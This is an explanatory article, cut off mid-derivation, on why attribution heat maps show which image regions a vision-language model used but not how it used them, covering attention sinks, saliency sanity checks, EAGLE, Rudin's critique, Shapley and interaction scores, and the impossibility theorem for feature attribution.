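# Why knowing which image regions matter does not explain how a vision-language model reaches its answer

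## How a vision-language model gets from an image and a question to an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and produces either text or a score for how well the two match. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read scanned documents and operate software from screenshots. To check an answer, researchers usually start by finding out which parts of the image it depended on. They have many tools for this, most of which lay a heat map over the image. This is a form of localisation, a term for any method that identifies which image regions, tokens or model parts matter. A region is a part of the image, in practice a set of patches or a bounding box. Localisation does not explain how the model used a region, meaning the computation that turned the information there into the answer. Understanding why requires some knowledge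 of how the model gets from pixels to words.

### Match scores and written answers

Some vision-language models do not generate text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known of these, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the whole image into a single vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and the output is the cosine similarity of the two. Training raises the similarities of the $N$ matching pairs in each batch and lowers those of the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings. To classify an image, a user writes out candidate labels and picks the one with the highest score. CLIP therefore cannot answer an open question unless someone supplies the possible answers. Image and text are combined only in the final similarity calculation,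 so the text cannot interact with individual parts of the image before then.

Generative models, which write their answers, have three parts: a vision encoder, a small projector and a language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own. They trained only the projector between them, which had 50 million parameters. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects. Without the images it still scored 42.3%, where random guessing would get 12.2%. The score without images comes from the language prior, the answer a model tends to give from the wording and its world knowledge alone. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the model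 relied much on the image.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The encoder begins by cutting the image into square patches, a method that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced as the Vision Transformer. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A 336-pixel square with 14-pixel patches, for instance, makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. A stack of layers then processes all the patches together.

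In those layers every patch can take in information from every other patch. After encoding, the vector for a patch in the middle of a refrigerator door no longer represents only those pixels, and it may include information about the table beside the refrigerator. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, warn that in their own experiments the tokens inside an object's bounding box can carry information from outside it. This makes heat maps harder to interpret, since a method that scores tokens can attribute information to the refrigerator's patches that the encoder copied there from elsewhere.

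The projector then maps each patch vector into the space the language model uses for its words. The resulting vector, called a visual token, represents one patch of the image inside the model. Lee and colleagues write that the language model takes in the projected patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

Current models vary the scheme. In Qwen3-VL, an openly downloadable family used in many experiments on this subject, the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 2B version uses 16-pixel patches (*ReLoop-UME*, 2026), so each token covers a square 32 pixels wide. The Qwen series also moved from a fixed input of 448 by 448 pixels to a token count that changes with image size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

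Visual information also enters Qwen3-VL at more than one place. The model takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens at the first three layers of the language model, a design called DeepStack. Du and colleagues tested which entry the answers depend on by recolouring an object in a photograph from red to blue, then giving the edited version to some entries and the original to the others. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object at the first entry changed 65–74% of the answers about its colour, and recolouring it at the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5% for the first entry and 63% for the later ones. Evidently, a model's architecture reveals little about which entry its answers depend on.

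### Inside the language model

The language model receives one long sequence: the visual tokens, then the tokens of the question, then the position at which the answer begins. Each position holds a vector, its hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

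$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention module and $f$ the output of the feedforward module.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of itself and all earlier positions. The comparisons become weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads". Since the image comes before the question in these models, information can pass from visual tokens to question tokens but not back. The visual tokens for a refrigerator are therefore the same whether the question is about the refrigerator or the floor, and the model can select what is relevant only when later positions attend to them.

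A feedforward layer transforms the vector at one position and has no access to the others. Only attention moves information between positions, so information about a table on the right of the picture must pass through attention to reach the position where the model produces its answer. It may get there in one step or by way of the question tokens. Along the way, feedforward layers can transform it, for example from something like the look of a table into something closer to the word "table".

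After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix with one row for every word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The most probable word is the answer, or its first word. The model does not have to record any intermediate result of this process in a form that a person could read.

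### The white refrigerator

One question will serve as an example throughout: which piece of furniture stands to the right of the white refrigerator? Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, use it to illustrate how a chained question can go wrong. It is in the style of GQA, a dataset of 113,000 photographs and 22 million questions that Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, generated by computer from detailed annotations. For each photograph GQA has a scene graph, which lists the objects with their bounding boxes, their attributes and their relations to one another. For each question it has a small program that spells out the steps to the answer. For the refrigerator the program would run roughly like this:

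select: refrigerator → filter: white → relate: to the right of → query: name

Answering the question means finding the refrigerator, checking its colour, following the relation to the object on its right, and naming that piece of furniture. The scene graph links the objects in these steps to boxes in the image, which makes GQA popular with researchers who want to know where a model should be getting its evidence.

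The program describes what the question means, not what a model does to answer it, and a model that learned from images, questions and answers had no particular reason to follow the program's steps. Hudson and Manning built GQA partly because models were doing well on earlier datasets by making educated guesses. Even on GQA, a model with no access to the images answered 42.1% of questions correctly, compared with 54.1% for strong models of the time. More recently, Gupta and colleagues replaced the photographs with plain grey or random noise and found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on questions that depend on filtering by an attribute, but 32.0% on questions that depend on a relation. Both how much the image matters and how the model fails depend on the kind of step.

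Suppose now that the photograph shows a kitchen with a table to the right of a white refrigerator, and that the model answers "table". There are three separate things to ask about that answer:

- Where is the evidence? In the regions that show the refrigerator and the table.
- What does the model take from it? The table's region contains a category, a colour, a material, a size and a position, and the model may have taken any of these.
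- What does the model do with it? It might compare two positions, look up a name, or confirm a guess it had already formed.

Suppose a heat map for this question highlights only the refrigerator and the table, and these are exactly the regions the answer depended on. Whether real attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution, come close to this accuracy is a separate problem. The map fits a model that carried out all four steps. It fits equally well a model that recognised a refrigerator, classified the room as a kitchen, favoured "table" as the usual kitchen furniture and used the table's region only to confirm that answer. It also fits a model that named the most prominent piece of furniture near the refrigerator and ignored left and right. If there is only one refrigerator in the room, the map cannot show whether the model used the word "white", because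 the same region would be highlighted either way.

These models give the same answer for this photograph but different answers for others. If a chair were to the right of the refrigerator and the table to the left, the model that ignores sides might well still answer "table". If the photograph also included a black refrigerator with a cupboard on its right, the colour check would start to matter. The heat map of the original photograph shows only where the evidence is, so it can't predict what would happen in either case, although anyone who understood how the model reached its answer could.

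### Ablation, knockout and patching

To get further, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. Three interventions do most of this work.

**Ablation** replaces an internal activation with an uninformative value and measures the change in the output. Gupta and colleagues overwrite the hidden states of the visual tokens inside an object's box at one layer, using the average over all the image's visual tokens. They then measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Other versions use zeros instead of the average, or remove a feedforward layer's output at chosen positions. In the example, ablation would mean overwriting the hidden states of the table's tokens and checking whether "table" becomes less likely.

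**Attention knockout** stops one set of tokens from attending to another at chosen layers. It sets the relevant attention weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one, leaving all the vectors in place. For example, one could stop the answer position from attending to the table's tokens while the question tokens still attend to them. This tests the direct route from the table to the answer position, while information can still travel indirectly through the question tokens.

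**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another. It also goes by the names interchange intervention and causal tracing. In the standard form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out for text models, it takes three runs: a clean run on the original input, a corrupted run on an altered input with a different answer, and a patched run, which is the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the clean run. With $m$ as some measure of the output, the normalised patching effect is

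$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of zero means the patch changed nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, the clean input could be the kitchen photograph, and the corrupted input the same photograph with a chair in place of the table. Here $m$ is the logit of "table" minus the logit of "chair". With invented numbers, if $m$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 after patching the tokens at the table's position, the effect is 7.5 divided by 10, or 0.75.

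Ablation and knockout show that the model needs something, whereas patching shows that an activation carries specific information, which the experimenter chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations for this sentence hold its language, the landmark and the fact that a location should follow, so ablating them does damage if any of these matter. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. In the kitchen example, patching between a table and a chair tests for the furniture's category, while patching between a brown table and a grey one tests for its colour, which should make no difference to this question. Patching can therefore provide evidence about what the model takes from a region, provided the two images differ in only one respect.

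The choice of corrupted input can strongly affect the result. When Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with random noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another real subject. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping subjects instead.

A null result from ablation or knockout is poor evidence that a component was unused, because the model may have compensated through another route. When Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, blocked the final token of Qwen3-VL-4B from attending to the image, the model recognised objects as well as before, even though patching had shown that it normally gets object information directly from the visual tokens. A drop in performance is better evidence,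 since it suggests that the model needed the component under those conditions.

Patching is also limited. Zhang and Nanda describe it as a tool for localisation, and by itself it does only that. Suppose that patching the table's tokens at some middle layer gives an effect close to one. Those vectors then carry whatever distinguishes a table from a chair, and the rest of the network can turn it into the right word. But the score does not explain how the model came to read those tokens rather than the tokens of a stool on the other side of the refrigerator, which is part of what the model does with the evidence.

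## What an importance score for a region says and leaves out

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. For a vision-language model that writes its answers, this output is usually the logit or probability of one word, such as "table" for the question about the white refrigerator. The parts may be pixels, patches or larger regions, and colouring the photograph by their scores gives a heat map.

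"How much it contributed" can mean several things, and every method has to settle on one. Most compare the real input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image, a blurred copy or an average over the training data. Many methods aim for a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

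Here $f$ is the model's output and $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$. If the logit of "table" is 6 for the kitchen photograph and 1 for a plain grey image, a complete method gives the regions scores that sum to 5.

### Four sources of scores

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. It is cheap but can miss important evidence. If the model is already certain that it sees a table, a slight change to one pixel makes no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even at the pixels that made it certain. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

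$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores are complete, but they depend heavily on the baseline. With a white baseline, every pure white pixel of the refrigerator has $x_i = x_i'$ and scores zero, no matter how much the model relied on it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the $n$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. A part's score is the change in output when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could arrive:

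$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The number of possible sets doubles with every added part, so for hundreds of patches SHAP, the standard software, has to sample the sets or group the patches. The exact calculation is easy with two parts. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to split the credit for a response between the whole image and the whole text.

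Masking methods cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Some cover one region at a time, while one called RISE averages over many random masks. These methods test the model's behaviour directly and need no access to its internals. However, a photo of a kitchen with a grey rectangle over the table is unlike the photos the model learned from, so the output may change partly because the image is unusual.

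Finally, there are attention weights. The model computes them anyway and they add up to one, so they look like ready-made importance scores.

A region's importance score depends heavily on the method used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model that reasons in writing before it answers, where one image patch shows an officer's cap that supports the answer. The patch ranks 164th of 176 if the method counts only direct influence on the answer, 51st if it follows the strongest path through the written reasoning, and 2nd if it adds up all the paths.

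### Attention weights as explanations

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in text models were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one means by the word. It also showed that the alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence did not prove the learned weights useless. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did, rather than only sounding right. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) made the more practical objection that anyone who wants faithful importance scores could use the methods designed to produce them.

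There is now a more concrete reason to distrust raw attention in vision-language models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how question tokens distribute their attention over the image in ten models. In seven of them, at the layer where the effect was strongest, a few image tokens outside the object being asked about received between a quarter and four fifths of that attention. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four of these "attention sinks" per image, which received over a thousand times an even share of the attention.

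Some image tokens attract attention because their key vectors point in the same direction as the key of a text token that attracts attention from every query, whatever its content. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys to remove this pull, the attention went back to the text token. In the four affected models that use full attention in every layer, the most-attended image token almost never lay on the object the question was about before the edit. Afterwards it did so in 16–72% of images, depending on the model, but accuracy changed by at most three points. A model can therefore have very different attention maps with nearly the same accuracy.

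These sinks have very small value vectors, so they pass on almost nothing. In the three Gemma-4 models, however, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and the model uses them, so nobody can dismiss a sink without checking it. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) assigns an important role to sinks that originate in the vision encoder, on the grounds that they receive several times as much attention as ordinary tokens. That is weak evidence, since the question is whether attention indicates importance.

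Attention maps also vary by layer. According to *SAGE* (2026), attention changes with the prompt mainly in the middle layers, while early and late layers each tend to attend to the same image regions whatever the prompt. A map from a late layer might therefore look the same for a question about the refrigerator as for one about the floor.

### Checking that a map depends on the model

Other kinds of map can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a map of an image classifier should, at minimum, change when you destroy what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from normal networks with maps from networks that could only memorise, because their training labels had been shuffled.

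Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after heavy randomisation, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones.

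Later work made the test less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when a picture contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps would not be the method's fault. They built tasks with two objects per image, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of random noise get excellent scores, because one noise pattern does not resemble another. They also found that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a good map should stay partly the same. They concluded that researchers should not use the test to rank methods.

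Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among others. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures gave conflicting results for one kind of map. Its cosine similarity after full randomisation was still 0.963, which alone would look like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on what the model learned, not how the model uses a region.

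### EAGLE

Many of these methods were developed for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones as well as on the image. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, a masking method for this setting. It searches for a small set of regions that is both sufficient and indispensable for whichever word or words the user picks from the output.

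EAGLE first divides the image into about 64 regions of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. Let $V$ be the set of all regions and $p(S)$ the probability of the chosen token when the model sees only the regions in $S$, with the prompt and the earlier words of the answer unchanged. For a single token, EAGLE scores a set by

$$F(S) = p(S) + \bigl(1 - p(V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

The first term, the insight score, is high if the regions are enough to produce the token. The second, the necessity score, is high if the token becomes unlikely without them. When there are several tokens, EAGLE adds up their scores.

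Trying all $2^{64}$ sets is impossible, so EAGLE searches greedily. It tries each region alone and keeps the one with the highest $F$, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest $F$ until it has ranked them all. This takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. The gain in $F$ at each step determines how much consecutively ranked regions differ on the heat map.

The ranking also helps to separate visual evidence from the language prior. EAGLE reveals the regions in ranked order and tracks the probability of each word in the answer. If a word's probability hardly changes, the word depends mainly on the language prior. Chen and colleagues prefer this to comparing the full image with no image, because the probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

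The standard measures for such methods are insertion, the average probability as regions are added in ranked order (higher is better), and deletion, the average probability as they are removed (lower is better). For single words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE scored 0.81 on insertion and 0.21 on deletion, against 0.58 and 0.32 for the best alternative. Its highest-scoring point fell inside the correct object's box in 78% of cases, compared with 67% for the best alternative. For full answers to questions about images, EAGLE's advantage in insertion was much smaller, 0.78 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how much such answers depend on reasoning and language priors.

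The insertion and deletion results are less impressive than they look, because EAGLE's search directly optimises them. Summing $F$ along the ranking gives the insertion curve plus one minus the deletion curve. Token Activation Map, the method EAGLE is compared with, also has a basic weakness. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes it as scoring each image position by how well that position's last-layer hidden state matches the answer word. The position that produces the answer never uses those states, so they cannot have caused the answer.

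Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test on hallucinations. They took wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object was in a picture and used EAGLE to find the regions responsible. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, hiding at most 10% of the regions corrected 77.5% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for the best competing method. However, the procedure requires someone to know that the answer was wrong.

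These results identify image regions that changed the model's answer. Chen and colleagues say that the results reveal "why it went wrong", but if an answer includes a snowboard that is not there, hiding a patch of snow may correct it whether the model misidentified a shape in the snow as a board or merely associated snowboards with snowy scenes.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already objected to this kind of inference. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

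1. An explanation of a model should give an understanding of how the model works.
2. An explanation that is separate from the model cannot match it everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. A saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but it contains nothing about how the classifier uses the rest.
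4. The maps for two different answers can be almost the same. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with an attention map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially alike.
5. Such a map therefore cannot explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

Knowing where a network looks does not explain "what it is doing with that part of the image". Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable by design.

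The second premise is the weakest when applied to maps, because a map is a summary and can be accurate about what it covers without reproducing the whole model. Whether the fourth holds depends on the method, since one that scores each answer separately may well produce different maps for a husky and a flute. Rudin adds that papers often show only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see when the maps for other labels look much the same.

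The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and better maps do not remove the difficulty. If the map for "table" highlights the table and the map for "chair" highlights nothing, the maps differ as they should, but they still do not show which strategy led the model to "table". One can accept this without accepting Rudin's conclusion about which models to use.

### AND, OR and average

A small calculation shows exactly what the scores lose. Take two cues in the kitchen photograph, the refrigerator (A) and the table (B), and let the output be 1 if the model is certain of "table" and 0 if it gives the word no support. The baseline is the photograph with both cues masked. Here are three possible models:

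| Model | Neither visible | Only A | Only B | Both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

The AND model needs both cues, as a model that used the relation between them would. The OR model needs only one, because the refrigerator suggests a kitchen, where a table is likely, and the table itself is direct evidence. The average model weights each cue by half and adds them.

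With two cues, the Shapley value of A is the average of its effect when it arrives first and its effect when it arrives second:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(A) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(AB) - v(B)\bigr)$$

For AND the two effects are 0 and 1, for OR they are 1 and 0, and for the average model they are both ½. The two effects average ½ in each model, and by symmetry B gets the same score. With both cues visible in the photograph, all three models give the same answer and have the same map, but they behave differently when something covers the refrigerator.

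Computing the scores more precisely would not distinguish the models. The scores must add up to 1 and the cues are interchangeable, so any complete method that treats interchangeable cues alike must give each of them ½. EAGLE's score is not complete in this sense, but it also fails to distinguish the models. For A alone, insight and necessity are 0 and 1 under AND, 1 and 0 under OR, and ½ and ½ for the average. Either value would distinguish the models by itself, but EAGLE adds the two, so $F$ is 1 in all three cases.

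Masking one cue at a time does distinguish the three models, since the output falls by 1 for the AND model, by 0 for the OR model and by ½ for the average model. But the OR model then gets a blank map, as though neither cue mattered. Interaction scores, which measure the joint effect of a pair of inputs, also distinguish the models.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a related problem is very general. They consider a user who sees only an input's attribution scores and wants to know how the model behaves near that input, for example whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly.

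The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as networks of moderate size can be. At least part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood of the input.

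Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between two kinds of local behaviour from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of a correct verdict when the model behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance when it behaves in the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

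An example with one feature shows why. A patch has brightness 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Model 1's output rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at brightness 0.5, and keeps rising. Model 2's output also starts at 0, but it reaches 1.2 at brightness 0.4 and then falls, passing through 1 at brightness 0.5. By completeness, the patch's score is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Yet brightening the patch slightly raises model 1's output and lowers model 2's. The score depends on the difference from a distant baseline, so it doesn't determine the slope at the patch's actual brightness.

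To test whether real networks behave better than these constructions, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image networks were small classifiers and the features were single pixels, so the experiments provide little evidence about scores for whole regions in a large vision-language model.

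The theorem is also narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not cover plain gradients, which are fully reliable for sufficiently small changes, or masking methods that are not complete. Users who know more about the model may still be able to rely on the scores, which are accurate if the model is linear, for instance. The theorem also concerns behaviour near one input, which is only part of what someone would want to know about how the model uses a region.

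Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. Gradients are uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it may be any decision tree. Both become informative when the possible models are suitably restricted, for example to functions with low gradients and curvature for gradients, or to shallow trees for SHAP. They prove this for tabular data and leave images to future work.

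### Where a map is enough

For some purposes, location is most of what a user needs. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined why CLIP gives similar vectors to two photographs of garbage trucks. Their method goes slightly beyond an ordinary heat map because it scores pairs of features, one from each image. They found that CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner of both photographs. When they pasted the logo onto every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In a medical version of CLIP, the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text annotations on the scans.

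These findings are useful even though the maps do not describe the computation. A logo in the corner is not valid evidence for the type of truck, so relying on it is a fault however the model uses it. Relying on the table in the kitchen photograph is not necessarily a fault, because good and bad strategies both use it. The logo experiment also shows a sensible way to use maps, which is to look for possible faults and then confirm them by changing the images.

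If the user already has a precise question, the map may be unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running a model on enough altered copies of an input can show whether it is sensitive to a feature, provided there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Their example tests whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single pixel would need only five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions.

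The kitchen question can also be narrow. Swapping the table with a chair on the other side of the refrigerator directly tests whether the model takes left and right into account.

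## What scoring pairs of regions and words adds

Attribution methods can score the words of a question as well as the regions of an image. Researchers usually score the two separately, which produces a heat map and a set of highlighted words. For the kitchen question, the map might highlight the refrigerator and the table, while the word scores highlight "right" and "refrigerator". These separate results don't show whether the model linked those words to those regions.

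### Separate maps for image and text

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. One map highlights hazy areas of the lungs, and the other highlights the word "cough" in the notes. Both look sensible to a doctor. The model may have combined the two signs, or it may have learned that "cough" often accompanies the label "pneumonia" and ignored the X-ray. The maps fit either case, so a doctor who saw them side by side might wrongly believe the X-ray had confirmed the diagnosis.

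Agarwal's example is hypothetical, but *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model that ignores X-rays. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" every time. On a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, always answering "yes" would score 100%. Three other vision-language models did use the image. They changed about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, and about a quarter when the correct answer stayed the same.

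Agarwal proposes three requirements for explaining models with several kinds of input. "Granger modality influence" concerns what happens when a neutral input, such as a blank image, replaces one source. If $\Delta f$ is the change in the model's output and $\Delta E$ the change in the explanation for that source, then for some constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ every input must satisfy

$$\Delta E \ge \alpha\,\Delta f - \beta$$

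If the diagnosis changes sharply without the X-ray, the X-ray's map must therefore change too. Agarwal writes that this also prevents an explanation from overstating a source's role, but the inequality only sets a minimum for the map's change. When the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f$ is zero and any map satisfies the inequality, including the misleading one in the example.

"Synergistic faithfulness", like EAGLE, tests whether the highlighted parts of a source are sufficient and necessary for the output, here with the other source left intact. That map would fail because removing the highlighted lung areas would not change the output. However, if the X-ray and the notes were each enough for the diagnosis, every explanation would fail the removal test. Passing the test also does not show how the model combined its sources, because a model that needs both can pass, and so can one that adds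 up their contributions.

The last requirement, "unified stability", is that small changes to either source should not alter the explanation much. In one of Agarwal's tests, after a slight change to a photograph of a dog, the caption stayed the same but the concept "memes" scored higher than "puppy".

A single number may be enough if the only concern is that a model ignored the image. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how far each word and image region pulls the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. It combines these values into a bias score for each answer. Across nine models on a benchmark for language priors, accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores and 15% for the tenth with the highest. The score indicates whether the text or the image had more influence, but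 not how the model used them together.

### The interaction score

An interaction score compares the joint effect of two parts with the sum of their separate effects. As before, $v$ is the model's output when only certain parts are visible:

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

The parts can be two regions, two words, or a region and a word. Take again the refrigerator (A) and the table (B) in the three models that all gave them Shapley values of ½:

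| Model | Calculation | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 |
| Average | 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |

The Shapley values hid this difference because they include half of the interaction. With two parts,

$$\phi_A = v(A) - v(\emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(A,B)$$

which comes to 0 + ½ for AND, ½ + 0 for the average and 1 − ½ for OR. The method that Yuan and colleagues use to divide credit between image and text has the same effect. An answer that needs both sources and an answer that either source would support can get the same even split.

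*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the formula to models that control robots, treats a negative score as a sign of either redundancy or suppression. As an example of suppression, suppose a model answers "table" when only the table is visible, but not when the refrigerator is visible too. The score is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same as for OR.

The score also depends on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose the logit for "table", relative to the only alternative, is −4 with neither object visible, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. The interaction in logits is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the model adds the evidence from the two objects. The probabilities are about 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88, which give an interaction of +0.36. The same model therefore looks like the average model in logits and partly like the AND model in probabilities.

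The score of a pair can also depend on which other parts of the photograph are visible, so methods usually average the score over many combinations of visible parts.

### Second-order attribution in CLIP

CLIP is a good place to start with pairs, because its image and text meet only in the final similarity calculation. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, used this to divide the match score among pairs of image patches and caption words. Write the score for image $a$ and caption $b$ as $f(a,b) = g(a) \cdot h(b)$, where $g$ and $h$ are the two encoders. The derivation goes as follows:

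1. Choose an uninformative image $r_a$, here a black one, and an uninformative caption $r_b$, made of padding tokens.
2. Take the interaction score of the whole image with the whole caption, $f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$.
3. Rewrite it as a double integral of the second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial y_j$, which measures how much changing number $j$ in the caption's representation alters the effect of number $i$ in the image's. The integral runs from the black image to the real one and from the empty caption to the real one.
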